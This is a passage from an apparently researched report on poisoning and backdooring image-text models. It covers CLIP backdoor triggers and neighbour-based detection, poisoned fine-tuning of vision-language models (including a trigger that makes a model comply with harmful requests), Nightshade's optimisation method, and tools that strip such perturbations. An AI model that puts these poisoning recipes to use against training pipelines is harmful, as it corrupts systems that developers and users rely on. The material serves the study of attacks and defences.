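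They suggest that once there are enough poisoned pictures, enlarging the dataset makes no difference. But the results would also fit an attack that works only if poisoned pictures make up some minimum share of the dataset. The backdoor with 75 pictures began to weaken when they made up somewhere between 0.0075% and 0.00375% of the data. A set of 300 pictures would fall to that share only in a dataset of more than 4 million pairs, and the test stopped at 3 million.

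The results for targeted poisoning suggest that success depends more on the poisoned share of the dataset than on the number of copies. In YFCC, a second dataset with 15 million pairs, 15 copies of the target picture worked only 20% of the time, compared with 40% for three copies among 3 million. With 32 models, some of that gap could be chance. In the LAION-400M trial, 1,000 copies worked in six cases out of ten. They should have done far better than three copies if only the number mattered, although the outsider in that trial could only reuse captions already on the list.

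An outsider would probably need more pictures to poison CLIP when its training collection is larger, but this offers little protection. Even if the required share stayed constant at 0.0001%, misleading a model about one picture would take only 6,000 copies in a collection of 6 billion.

### Pictures with distant neighbours

A few hundred false pairs among millions are practically impossible to find by eye. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that the pairs' rarity makes them detectable. Many links in Conceptual Captions had died by then, so the researchers could download only 2.3 million pairs, and a poisoning rate of 0.01% meant about 230 pictures. With "banana" as the false label, the checkerboard backdoor worked 100% of the time, twice the rate that Carlini and Terzis had reported, probably because the planted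 captions used the same stock phrases as the test.

Their method first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, because only a model that has learned the trigger gives the poisoned pictures unusual embeddings. Training takes about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The detector then draws random batches and measures how far each picture's embedding lies from its neighbours.

If 0.01% of pictures are poisoned, a batch of 1,024 that contains one poisoned picture has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1023) of containing no others. In that case, the poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are clean pictures a long way off, because the trigger has moved it to a separate region. A clean photograph of a beach, by contrast, usually has other beaches or at least other landscapes nearby.

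Distance alone can be misleading, because some harmless pictures also lie in thinly populated regions. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, corrects for this by comparing a picture with its own neighbours. Let d_k(q) be the distance from picture q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(q) the set of its k nearest neighbours. Then

SLOF_k(q) = (1/k) Σ_{o ∈ N_k(q)} d_k(q) / d_k(o)

Huang and colleagues set k to 16. Suppose a poisoned picture's sixteenth neighbour is at a distance of 0.9, while each of its 16 neighbours has its own sixteenth neighbour at 0.6. The picture's score is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If a harmless but unusual picture also has its sixteenth neighbour at 0.9, and so do all its neighbours, its score is 1. Because the score uses the sixteenth neighbour instead of the first, it still works when the batch contains two or three poisoned pictures.

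The table gives some of Huang and colleagues' results for two kinds of image encoder, the older ResNet-50 and the transformer-based ViT-B-16. The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned picture has a higher SLOF than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The middle column shows how often the attack still worked after the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new ResNet-50 on the rest. They ranked the pictures for removal using a score closely related to SLOF.

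| Poison | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: detection score | ResNet-50: attack success after removal | ViT-B-16: attack success | ViT-B-16: detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target picture, no trigger | 100.0% | 99.96% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 98.51% |
| Checkerboard, false captions | 100.0% | 99.86% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 96.42% |
| Checkerboard, original captions | 95.0% | 97.10% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.48% |
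| Colour filter over the whole picture | 78.7% | 99.61% | 9.6% | 41.4% | 97.71% |
| Faint overlay of another image | 75.9% | 99.88% | 0.6% | 95.8% | 88.43% |
| Three triggers with different outputs | 74.7% | 98.74% | 15.0% | 36.2% | 86.16% |

The poisoning rate was 0.01% for the single target picture and for the checkerboard on ResNet-50, 0.07% for the checkerboard with original captions, and 0.1% for everything else.

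The detector did worst on the clean-label attack, in which the researchers pasted the checkerboard only onto pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. This attack also best suits someone who has bought a domain and cannot change the captions. On ViT-B-16 the detector scored 71.48%, not far above guessing. The attack's low success rate on that encoder, 19%, doesn't by itself explain the score, because a backdoor based on slightly warping the picture worked only 12.2% of the time there and the detector scored 96.59% on it. With ResNet-50 and a dataset of 12 million pairs, the clean-label attack worked 91.5% of the time and the detector scored 89.73%.

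Huang and colleagues recommend using ResNet-50 to find the poison even if the final model will use a different architecture, since the collector controls the training and can choose a different encoder for each stage. On ViT-B-16, the plain distance to the sixteenth-nearest neighbour often detected poison better than SLOF, and it scored 99.68% on the faint overlay.

A high score can still mean many false alarms, because there are so many clean pictures. To catch 95% of the checkerboard pictures with ResNet-50, the collector would have to discard 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,800 clean pictures to remove some 220 poisoned ones. To catch the same share in the clean-label attack, the collector would have to discard 11% of the clean data, or a quarter of a million pictures, and with ViT-B-16, 79%.

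### Removing a tenth of the data

The collector can disable a backdoor by removing enough of the poisoned pictures, even if some remain. Removing 10% of the data cut the success rate of both checkerboard attacks and the targeted attack to 0.0%. The colour filter attack still worked 9.6% of the time, and the attack using three triggers with different outputs worked 15.0% of the time. When Huang and colleagues added a second training objective that compares images with one another, no attack worked more than 0.3% of the time. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two training methods designed to resist poison, did less well on the unfiltered data, where the targeted attack still worked 100% of the time.

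Discarding 230,000 pictures to remove a few hundred poisoned ones reduced accuracy only slightly. For the checkerboard attack, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. (Both figures are low because 2.3 million pairs are very few for training CLIP.) The loss was small partly because many of the discarded pictures were useless. Some of the most suspicious were notices reading "this image is no longer available", which had replaced the original pictures but were still paired with their captions.

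The loss was sometimes larger. In one test with three triggers, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's embeddings for seven other image collections, and average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. A filter that removes outliers could also remove genuine photographs of rare subjects, and losing them would barely change the average.

The detector worked at higher poisoning rates than its logic would suggest. At 5%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 poisoned pictures, more than enough to give each one 16 poisoned neighbours, yet SLOF still scored 99.87%. At 10% its score fell to 63%, and the researchers raised it to 99.99% by comparing each picture with 256 neighbours instead of 16. A web-scale collection is unlikely to contain that much poison, but small datasets are more exposed, as the work on fine-tuning below shows.

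### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison and looked at the pictures it ranked as most unusual. Apart from the missing-image notices, they found 798 very similar pictures, about 0.03% of the data, that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The researchers could not print the pictures for licensing reasons, but anyone can find them by searching for the caption. They were probably a series of stock illustrations that someone had uploaded with the same description, and nothing suggests an attack. But because the researchers had needed less than a third as many pictures for their own checkerboard backdoor, they checked whether these pictures had become a trigger.

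To find out, they tried to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. They started from one of the cake pictures and adjusted a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered version of any ordinary picture x is x′ = m·Δ + (1 − m)·x. Over 250 steps, a program changed m and Δ to move the embedding of x′ towards that of the cake caption, with penalties to keep the covered area small and the pattern smooth. If the model has learned a backdoor, this search should find a pattern that works on almost any picture.

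The researchers ran the search on their own model, trained on Conceptual Captions, and on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes CLIP models. OpenCLIP had trained its model on Conceptual 12M, the larger successor to Conceptual Captions. Both searches produced a birthday-cake pattern. When added to ImageNet test pictures, the pattern had a success rate of 92.38% on the researchers' model and 98.92% on OpenCLIP's.

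One objection is that a determined search can find a misleading pattern for almost any output, backdoor or not. For comparison, Huang and colleagues repeated the search twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the resulting patterns worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. This supports their interpretation, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the shark searches started from random noise and the cake searches from a picture of a cake. Training a model on the same data without the 798 pictures would have been a cleaner test. The researchers also don't report how many cake pictures Conceptual 12M contains, so the origin of the pattern in the OpenCLIP model is less certain.

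The cake is nearly useless for an attack, since few applications would include that caption among the possible answers. But an outsider can look for more useful triggers without planting anything. A public list shows which captions recur hundreds of times, and these suggest what triggers a model may have learned.

Reese and colleagues describe similar flaws, which they call natural trojans and trace to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass. They point out that attackers could exploit these flaws in the same way as deliberate backdoors. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report backdoor-like features on the text side of OpenAI's own CLIP model. They found these features by optimising an embedding inserted among those of the ordinary words, so it is unclear whether anyone could type a word with the same effect. They had to add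 a step to their detector to separate natural backdoors from planted ones.

### Poisoned fine-tuning of vision-language models

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and produce a text answer. Such a model usually consists of an image encoder, often from CLIP, a language model, and a small network called an adapter or projector that connects them. Developers start with parts that are already trained, then fine-tune them, or train them further, on a much smaller set of pictures with questions and answers. Typical poisoning rates are 1% to 5%, at least 100 times the 0.01% that worked on CLIP.

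The difference is smaller in absolute numbers. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares twelve attacks, uses about 20,000 clean examples for fine-tuning, so poisoning rates of 1% and 5% mean about 200 and 1,000 poisoned examples. Both are of the same order as the 300 in Conceptual Captions. An outsider's main obstacle is getting any poisoned examples into a small and perhaps carefully chosen dataset.

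The benchmark's results for a small patch, used as a trigger on the open model LLaVA-1.5, show how much the rate can matter.

| Intended effect of the patch | Attack success at 1% | Attack success at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to answer | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| The model adds the attacker's text to its answer | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| The model complies with a harmful request | 32.3% | 97.1% |
| The model names the wrong object | 17.1% | 64.8% |
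| The model describes a different picture | 0.6% | 59.5% |

The patch accounts for little of even the 32.3% at the lower rate, since the model complied with 26.1% of the harmful requests without the patch. Triggers that cover the whole picture worked much better. A faint overlay at a rate of 1% reached 70% to 97% on LLaVA-1.5, but only 30% to 72% on Qwen2.5-VL.

Word triggers worked best, and for most of the intended effects they succeeded nearly every time at a 1% poisoning rate. When an attack combined a phrase with an image, the models learned to respond mainly to the phrase. This limits outsiders who can alter images but cannot control what users type. The attacks in the benchmark are also generally dirty-label, meaning that the outsider has to put false answers in the training data, and the mismatch between those answers and the inputs can reveal the poison.

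### Poison that keeps its correct caption

In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) change only the pictures and leave every caption correct, so incorrect captions no longer reveal the poisoned examples. The attack is meant to make a model describe people as dogs whenever a picture contains the trigger.

The attacker first computes the trigger, a faint pattern that makes pictures match their captions less closely in CLIP, the stand-in model. The attacker then chooses an ordinary picture with a correct caption and uses a second model to mark the region that most affects how a classifier reads it. A diffusion model redraws that region, and at each denoising step the attacker nudges the picture's CLIP embedding towards those of a picture containing the trigger and the text that goes with it. The result looks natural and still fits its caption, but a model that trains on it also learns something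 about the trigger. Each picture takes about 29 seconds to make.

With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack worked 84% to 88% of the time on captioning across four vision-language models. Earlier clean-label methods, which the researchers adapted from image classification, worked less than 15% of the time. With 2% poisoned, the attack worked about 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the method would also get past a search for outliers. Guo and colleagues warn that such attacks are very hard to find with anomaly detection, but the four defences they tested instead prune the model, reconstruct triggers, or examine inputs after training. A neighbour-based filter might miss the poison, because clean-label poison was already the hardest kind for SLOF, and at 5% each poisoned picture would share its batch with many others. On the other hand, the attack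 gives pictures of one thing some of the features of another, which could itself make them outliers.

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows their method. They gave this attacker control of the training itself, which an outsider would not have, and added the SLOF of the poisoned pictures to the loss so that training would lower their scores. The detection score rose slightly, from 99.86% to 100%. They explain that the attacker can make a poisoned picture blend in with one set of neighbours, but each random batch supplies a different set. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only the checkerboard with false captions at a rate of 0.01%, where the detector was already close to perfect. A realistic attacker would more likely change the pictures, perhaps by choosing ones that already lie near the target or by spreading the poison over many weak triggers.

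### Newer ways of cleaning data and models

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) compare pictures with known cases instead of searching for outliers. They assume that an expert has confirmed 20 pictures as clean, two from each of ten categories, and two as poisoned. A separate network, trained on other data, measures how similar every remaining picture is to these 22. For each remaining picture, the program averages the 22 labels, giving more weight to those of more similar pictures, and discards the picture if the average is closer to "poisoned" than to "clean".

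On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny labelled pictures, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures in targeted clean-label attacks while removing at most 2% of the data. The attacks then worked no more than 5% of the time. Backdoor attacks were harder to stop, and their success rates fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

The two confirmed cases are difficult to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. The method also relies on clean examples from every category. When the researchers chose these at random, the number of clean pictures removed by mistake rose from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Web captions do not fall into ten neat categories, and Han and colleagues did not test CLIP.

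A different approach leaves the data alone and repairs the model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, look at how fine-tuning has changed the model's weights. For each weight matrix they subtract the published original from the suspect version, which leaves the update ΔW, and break the update down into its main directions. They then fine-tune the original themselves for eight steps on 64 clean examples and do the same with that update. Most directions in the two updates differ by less than 30 degrees. In a backdoored model, one or a few stand almost at right angles to anything in the clean update, at more than 70 degrees. The researchers collect all the directions that differ by more than 50 degrees in a matrix D and delete them:

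W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

The researchers tested the repair on two vision-language models, two tasks and six attacks, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 24 combinations. Further training on clean data alone had left it above 83% for five of the six attacks on LLaVA-1.5's captions. Performance on ordinary pictures mostly held up, but in one of the few exceptions, LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39. An attacker who anticipated the method could bring the directions closer together during training, but the repair worked again when the researchers lowered the threshold to 20 degrees. A backdoor hidden well enough to survive the repair no longer functioned.

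This is a clear advance on January 2026, when Reese and colleagues still counted the problem as unsolved. But the method requires the original weights, and those weights must be clean. That is a reasonable requirement when the poison arrives during fine-tuning. The method does not help when the poison was in the scraped images used to train the original model, because the backdoor is then already in the original weights and the subtraction cancels it. Anyone who fine-tuned the OpenCLIP model and repaired it this way would still have the birthday cake backdoor.

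## Nightshade and the tools that remove it

Nightshade is a free program that artists can use to poison image generators. It slightly changes a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on the picture learns something false about a word in the caption. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago described the method in October 2023 and released the program a few months later. The artist usually owns the altered picture, and those who scrape it do so without permission. In the laboratory, 50 to 100 altered pictures were enough to make a model draw the wrong thing in response to a chosen word, but these tests used far less training data than commercial developers do. Other researchers have since built tools that detect and remove Nightshade's changes.

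### Few pictures for each word

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that a hundred poisoned pictures can matter even though Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on hundreds of millions. A model learns what a car looks like mainly from pictures with captions about cars, so an outsider has to compete only with those.

To find out how many pictures there are of each concept, the researchers counted words for things and styles in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a selection of LAION's better-looking images with 600 million pairs. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. The researchers call this concept sparsity.

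Counting words somewhat understates how common concepts are. A picture captioned "my new convertible" also adds to the model's training on cars, although the caption doesn't contain the word "car". But many words are much rarer than 0.04%, and an outsider can choose one of those.

### How Nightshade alters a picture

Suppose an outsider wants a model to draw cows when users ask for cars. The outsider starts with ordinary pictures of cars and their captions, uses a text encoder to find the 5,000 captions whose embeddings are closest to that of the word "car", and picks some of them at random. "A red car on a street" would probably qualify, but "My uncle's wedding, with his car behind the church" would not, because it would spread the false association over several words. The random selection makes it harder for a developer to rebuild the same set and filter it out.

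Next, the outsider asks an existing image generator for "a photo of a cow". Generated cows tend to be typical, so the poisoned pictures all push the model in much the same direction. Real photographs vary more, so their effects would partly cancel out.

For each caption, the outsider then takes the real photograph of a car that belongs to it, x, and searches for a perturbation δ that gives it nearly the same features as the generated cow, x_a:

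min_δ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

F is the feature extractor of a generator that the outsider can inspect. In a model like Stable Diffusion, this is the encoder that compresses each training image into a grid of numbers. The first term measures how far the altered car is from the cow in those features. The second term limits the visible change. It uses LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two pictures look, which runs both through a neural network, compares the network's responses at several layers, and gives zero for identical pictures. Shan and colleagues set the limit p at 0.07. Below the limit, the second term is zero and the program only reduces the first. Above it, the second term grows with the excess at a rate set by α.

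A person looking at the result sees a car with a correct caption, so this is clean-label poison. During training, the model receives only the image's compressed grid, which resembles that of a cow, and learns to produce cow-like grids when a caption mentions cars.

Nightshade limits how much it visibly changes an image, but the limit does not suit every picture. Its developers admit that the changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds (MediaNama, 2024), which make up most of many illustrations.

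### From 1,000 pictures to 100

Shan and colleagues first tried pairing unaltered pictures with the wrong captions, such as pictures of cows with captions about cars. For SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion released in 2023, this attack took 500 to 1,000 mismatched pairs per concept. With Nightshade's optimised pictures, 50 to 100 were enough.

The damage also spreads to related words. A model poisoned on "dog" draws "puppy" and "husky" wrongly too, because the text encoder gives these words similar embeddings. When the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", the model also produced wrong images for dragons and for the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy illustrator. A developer therefore cannot repair the model by checking a single word.

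The effects of separate attacks on different concepts add up. After about 250 attacks, SDXL could no longer produce usable pictures even for words that nobody had attacked. This is the most dramatic of the results, but at 100 pictures per attack, it required about 25,000 poisoned pictures. The researchers trained SDXL on 100,000 clean pairs, so the poison would have made up a fifth of the data, which is about the share they say older poisoning attacks typically needed.

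Some poisoning attacks do not depend on a particular word in the prompt. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) describes the Silent Branding Attack (2025), in which logos hidden in training images reappear in a model's output even when the user's request has nothing to do with them.

### Whether the result extends to full-scale training

Shan and colleagues tested four models. They trained one from scratch on a million clean image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The other three, including SDXL, were finished models that they trained further on 100,000 clean pairs. Developers also build new versions on old ones, so training a finished model further is realistic, but 100,000 pairs is very few for a commercial update.

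A small number of poisoned pictures can matter because of concept sparsity. If the 100,000 pairs resembled LAION-Aesthetic, a concept found in 0.04% of that dataset appeared in only about 40 of them. The 50 to 100 poisoned pictures would then have outnumbered the clean ones in that round of training, although the model had seen many more clean ones earlier. To keep the same proportion against 240,000 clean pictures, an outsider would need 300,000 to 600,000 poisoned ones.

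Another test by the researchers gives a lower estimate. When they added more clean pictures of the target concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew linearly, at about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. Two percent of 240,000 is 4,800, but the true requirement would be higher because "related" pictures include those whose captions use other words for the same thing. The estimates therefore range from several thousand pictures to several hundred thousand, and nobody has published a full-scale test that would narrow them down. A determined attacker could post several thousand pictures about one concept, but artists who each poison their own subjects would spread their efforts over many words.

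The outsider also has to guess which model a developer is training. Shan and colleagues reported that poison made with one model still worked on others, though less well. Some of the same researchers were later more pessimistic. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write that clean-label poison calculated for one model probably has little effect on another, because it relies on the first model's features.

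Later stages of training may weaken the poison further. Developers now commonly finish an image generator with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of generated pictures and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked at 14 image generators and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had gone through this stage. They also poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when users asked for a joker. When they then gave it clean preference training, the false link gradually faded. However, the clean training consisted of requests for jokers, and a developer unaware of the poison would have no reason to concentrate on that word. An outsider could also attack the preference training itself. Duan and colleagues did this by submitting pictures that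 looked harmless but had the features of something else, with success rates of up to 96.88%.

There seems to be no published evidence that Nightshade has changed the output of a commercial model. Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool from the same laboratory, have together had more than 8.8 million downloads, according to the website of LightShed, a removal tool discussed below. But that figure doesn't measure how many poisoned pictures people have posted, how many of those a developer collected, or how many got through the filters. The pictures also cannot affect models that already exist. Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead author, told The Markup (2023) that only newly posted images could have an effect. Developers who still hold clean copies of older pictures can go on using them. Outsiders would also find an effect hard to recognise, because image generators draw some things badly for ordinary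 reasons and outsiders don't know which words other people have poisoned.

### Glaze and the first attempts to remove it

Glaze, which came out earlier in 2023, addresses a narrower problem. Someone can imitate an artist by training an existing generator a little further on a handful of that artist's pictures. Glaze changes the pictures so that their features suggest a different style, which keeps the model from imitating the artist accurately. Its perturbations resemble Nightshade's, but their purpose is defensive, to hinder the copying of one style without affecting the model's general knowledge.

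Glaze protects an artist's own style even if no one else uses the tool. Nightshade's effect depends on many people each contributing a few altered pictures, and any harm to the model does not protect a particular artist. Some artists use both. Zakuga, for example, told Scientific American that she runs each picture through Nightshade and then Glaze, as the developers recommend. Treating a single picture can take hours, and she can sometimes see the changes, which she calls a "necessary sacrifice".

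Researchers soon found ways to undo Glaze. *GLEAN* (2024), which presents a removal tool of that name, gives a short history. One method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the picture and then passes it through a Stable Diffusion model that enlarges images. The model was trained on noisy pictures, so it removes the added noise and Glaze's pattern with it. Without the added noise, it leaves the pattern in place. Another method, DiffPure, also adds noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it. Glaze's developers replied with version 2.1, which they described as more resistant to such attacks, and pointed out that both methods lower the quality of the picture. *GLEAN* reports promising results from a tool trained on the output of version 2.1.

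Each new version of Glaze helps only with pictures that an artist has not yet posted. Anyone who has saved copies of earlier pictures can try every later removal tool on them.

### How LightShed finds and subtracts the poison

Nightshade has to be available to any artist who wants it, so developers of image generators can get it too. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) use this access to run clean pictures through the public tools and produce as many before-and-after pairs as they like. The difference within each pair is the exact perturbation, so a network can learn what perturbations look like.

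The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. An ordinary autoencoder tries to reproduce the picture. LightShed's learns to ignore what the picture shows and to reproduce only the perturbation, δ̂. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the program uses this output to decide whether someone has altered a picture. It calculates the Shannon entropy of δ̂,

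H = −Σ_v q_v log₂ q_v

where q_v is the share of the output that has the value v. For an untouched picture, the network should find almost nothing and produce a nearly uniform output, with an entropy close to zero. For a poisoned one, the output contains a pattern and the entropy is higher. If H passes a threshold, the program marks the picture as poisoned and subtracts the pattern, leaving x − δ̂.

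In the researchers' tests, LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms. It also works on Glaze, and a single trained network can recognise several kinds of perturbation. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* attributes this success to the regularity of the perturbations. The tools that add them keep producing similar patterns, which are simpler than the pictures underneath, though they could in principle change a picture in countless ways.

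Unlike the search for outliers in the previous section, LightShed doesn't require the developer to train a model on the suspect data first, so the developer can examine each picture on its own as it arrives. The researchers give their code only to people who request it by email for research purposes, but this does little to stop others from building the tool themselves, because the method and the tools that supply the examples are public.

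Artists would probably respond by switching to a new tool with a different pattern. LightShed's makers would then have to train it on that pattern, which they could do as soon as the new tool became public. A tool that only a few artists had would avoid this, but it could not produce enough poisoned pictures to affect a model.

### Asking an ordinary image model to clean the picture

By February 2026, removal no longer required a special tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image-editing models with instructions as simple as "Denoise this image". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and four open models, including FLUX and several versions of Stable Diffusion.

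These models suit the task partly because most of them first compress the picture, which keeps what people notice but tends to lose faint patterns. They have also learned from enormous numbers of clean pictures what an undamaged one looks like. The diffusion models also add noise and then remove it, as DiffPure does. A setting controls the amount of noise, and adding more destroys more of the protection but also more of the original picture.

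The researchers ran eight case studies on six kinds of protection, including watermarks and changes that protect face photographs. They did not test Nightshade or Glaze. The closest test was of Mist, another program that artists can use against imitation. The researchers used FLUX to clean 19 Van Gogh paintings that Mist had altered, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the results, and used CLIP to classify the style of the pictures that model generated. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three labels for 74.6% of the pictures, compared with 1.3% without cleaning and 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised tool. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the top label for only 4.1%. The researchers give no figure for paintings that Mist had never altered, so it is unclear how much of the style the cleaning recovered.

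In another test, they trained a model on small groups of cat pictures that had been altered by Mist and then cleaned with either GPT-4o or LightShed. They asked people to compare the cats it generated with cats generated after training on unaltered pictures. When the pictures had been cleaned with GPT-4o, people preferred the resulting cats more than 80% of the time for how well they fitted the description. When the pictures had been cleaned with LightShed, people preferred the cats from unaltered pictures more than 85% of the time. The researchers conclude that LightShed fails on Mist, even though its makers had supplied a version trained for Mist.

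The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Fifteen people judged 100 pairs across five treatments, or about 20 pairs per treatment. The judges also found no significant difference between cats generated from unaltered training pictures and cats generated from altered ones that nobody had cleaned. Mist did little visible harm in that test, so a poor result for LightShed may mean that it damaged the pictures, rather than that it left the protection intact.

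Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make protection that would survive cleaning. They included the cleaning model in the program that calculates the perturbation, so that each step accounted for it. The protection survived on 17% of the pictures for a scheme that protects face photographs, and on none for a scheme that marks pictures so that their owner can trace them.

Nightshade's changes are of the same general kind as Mist's, so they probably would not survive this treatment either, but only an experiment could confirm that. Cost is a more practical limit, because FLUX has 12 billion parameters and running it on every picture in a collection of billions would be expensive. This matters less to someone who wants to imitate one artist and has only a few pictures to clean. A large developer could reduce the cost by using a cheap detector such as LightShed's to find the altered pictures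 and running FLUX only on those.

### Machine captions as a defence and a target

Developers have adopted one defence, machine-written captions, for other reasons. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators and found usable information on the training data of ten. Since OpenAI reported in 2023 that such captions made DALL-E 3 much better, every documented model has used them. Except for OpenAI and Google, developers produced the captions with models that anyone can download.

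Recaptioning defeats simple mismatched pairs because the new caption describes what the picture shows. But Shan and colleagues found that it does nothing against Nightshade. The captioning model still correctly captions a Nightshade picture of a car as a car, because the perturbation targets the features of a different model, and the false features remain in the picture.

Wu and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on Nightshade, then turned to the captioning model itself. Their outsider takes a picture of a statue, x_r, and a picture of a cat, x_t, and solves

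min_δ Dist(φ(x_r + δ), φ(x_t)), subject to |δ| < ε

where φ is the captioning model's image encoder. The limit ε is 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A person still sees a statue, but the captioning model describes a cat. The developer's own software has then created a false pair, and a generator that learns from enough of them will draw statues when users ask for cats. The outsider no longer has to know anything about the generator. One popular captioning model may also supply captions for many generators.

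The table shows how often the attack fooled three captioning models on two image collections, LAION Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket. A model counted as fooled if its caption mentioned the cat but not the statue, and CLIP scored the caption as closer to the cat picture. The other columns show how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw what was requested after training on the false pairs. An unpoisoned model failed about 9% of the time.

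| Captioning model | Collection | Captioning model fooled | Generator fails after altered pictures | Generator fails after plain mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LAION Aesthetics | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| BLIP-3 | LAION Aesthetics | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| CogVLM | LAION Aesthetics | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| LLaVA | Photo-Concept-Bucket | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| BLIP-3 | Photo-Concept-Bucket | 93% | 98% | 92% |
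| CogVLM | Photo-Concept-Bucket | 91% | 95% | 85% |

The attack worked less well on LAION Aesthetics, probably because many of its pictures show one object on a plain background, which leaves little detail to hide a perturbation in. Changing the instruction to the captioning model made almost no difference. The altered pictures did slightly more harm than unaltered pictures with the same kind of false caption. Wu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation raises the generator's error on those pictures, so training changes the model more.

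As with Nightshade, the amount of clean data was small. The researchers attacked 25 concepts at once with 125 poisoned pictures each, which made up a quarter of the 12,500 pictures in the training set. They used only pictures that had already fooled the captioning model. With 25 pictures per concept, the generator still failed more than 60% of the time. They trained only one model from scratch, on about 500,000 pairs, of which 2.5% were poisoned, and it failed 97% of the time. No one has tested the attack with hundreds of millions of pairs.

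A developer can weaken these perturbations by transforming pictures before captioning them. Basic transformations disrupted most of the perturbations, but Wu and colleagues then made new ones that survived. DiffPure worked better, but it worsened the captions for every picture it processed. The outsider does not need a copy of the captioning model. The attack succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, which the researchers could not inspect.

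Public datasets make it easier to prepare an attack. Oh and colleagues released new captions for about 490 million images, all written by one open model, and documented both the model and its instructions. An outsider who expects others to caption images the same way can test altered pictures on that model. The dataset's quality check uses a second model from an unrelated family, which an altered picture might not fool. But the check covers only about 5,000 captions in each comparison, so it would almost certainly miss a few hundred false ones. Using several captioning models, as MONET's developers do, is a better safeguard because a perturbation made for one model may leave the other models' captions correct.

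### Whether raising the cost is enough

When Nightshade's developers released it, they told artists that AI companies would probably find ways around it. Their stated aim, quoted by MediaNama, is to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data". They argue that companies can ignore lists of artists who have opted out without anyone being able to tell. If every scraped picture might be poisoned, an AI company has to pay for checking, and at some point a licence becomes cheaper. Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory with Heather Zheng, said on a University of Chicago podcast that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

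Critics mainly worry that artists will trust the tools too much. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says Nightshade and Glaze offer "only a false sense of protection". Hanna Foerster, LightShed's first author, warns in a University of Cambridge article that artists who use the tools still risk having companies train on their work. Artists who trust the tools may post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline, and cannot take them back when the protection fails. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the tools are not "future-proof". LightShed's researchers present their work as a reason to build better tools, and say they want to help artists build them.

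The objection is stronger against Glaze than against Nightshade. People use Glaze to protect their own style, and if a stranger can remove the perturbation with a one-line instruction, they have spent hours processing a picture and slightly damaged it for no benefit. Nightshade could in principle serve its purpose even if developers caught nearly all the poison, as long as catching it was expensive.

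The developers' argument is still weakest on expense, because nobody has published an estimate of what it costs to counter Nightshade. LightShed checks each picture with one pass through a network, which probably adds little to a process that already scores every picture with CLIP and captions it with a large model. Defending the captioning model seems to have a bigger drawback, since the best defence made the captions worse. This gives some support to Wu and colleagues' prediction of a long contest that makes scraped data more expensive, although for now it is mostly artists who bear the burden.

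Artists could still benefit if Nightshade were easy to detect. A developer who detects its pattern could discard the picture, and the pattern would then work as an opt-out mark that software can read. But the developer could also subtract the pattern and keep the picture with almost the same effort. Which they choose depends on whether they have some other reason to respect the artist's wishes.

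## Altered face photographs against face recognition

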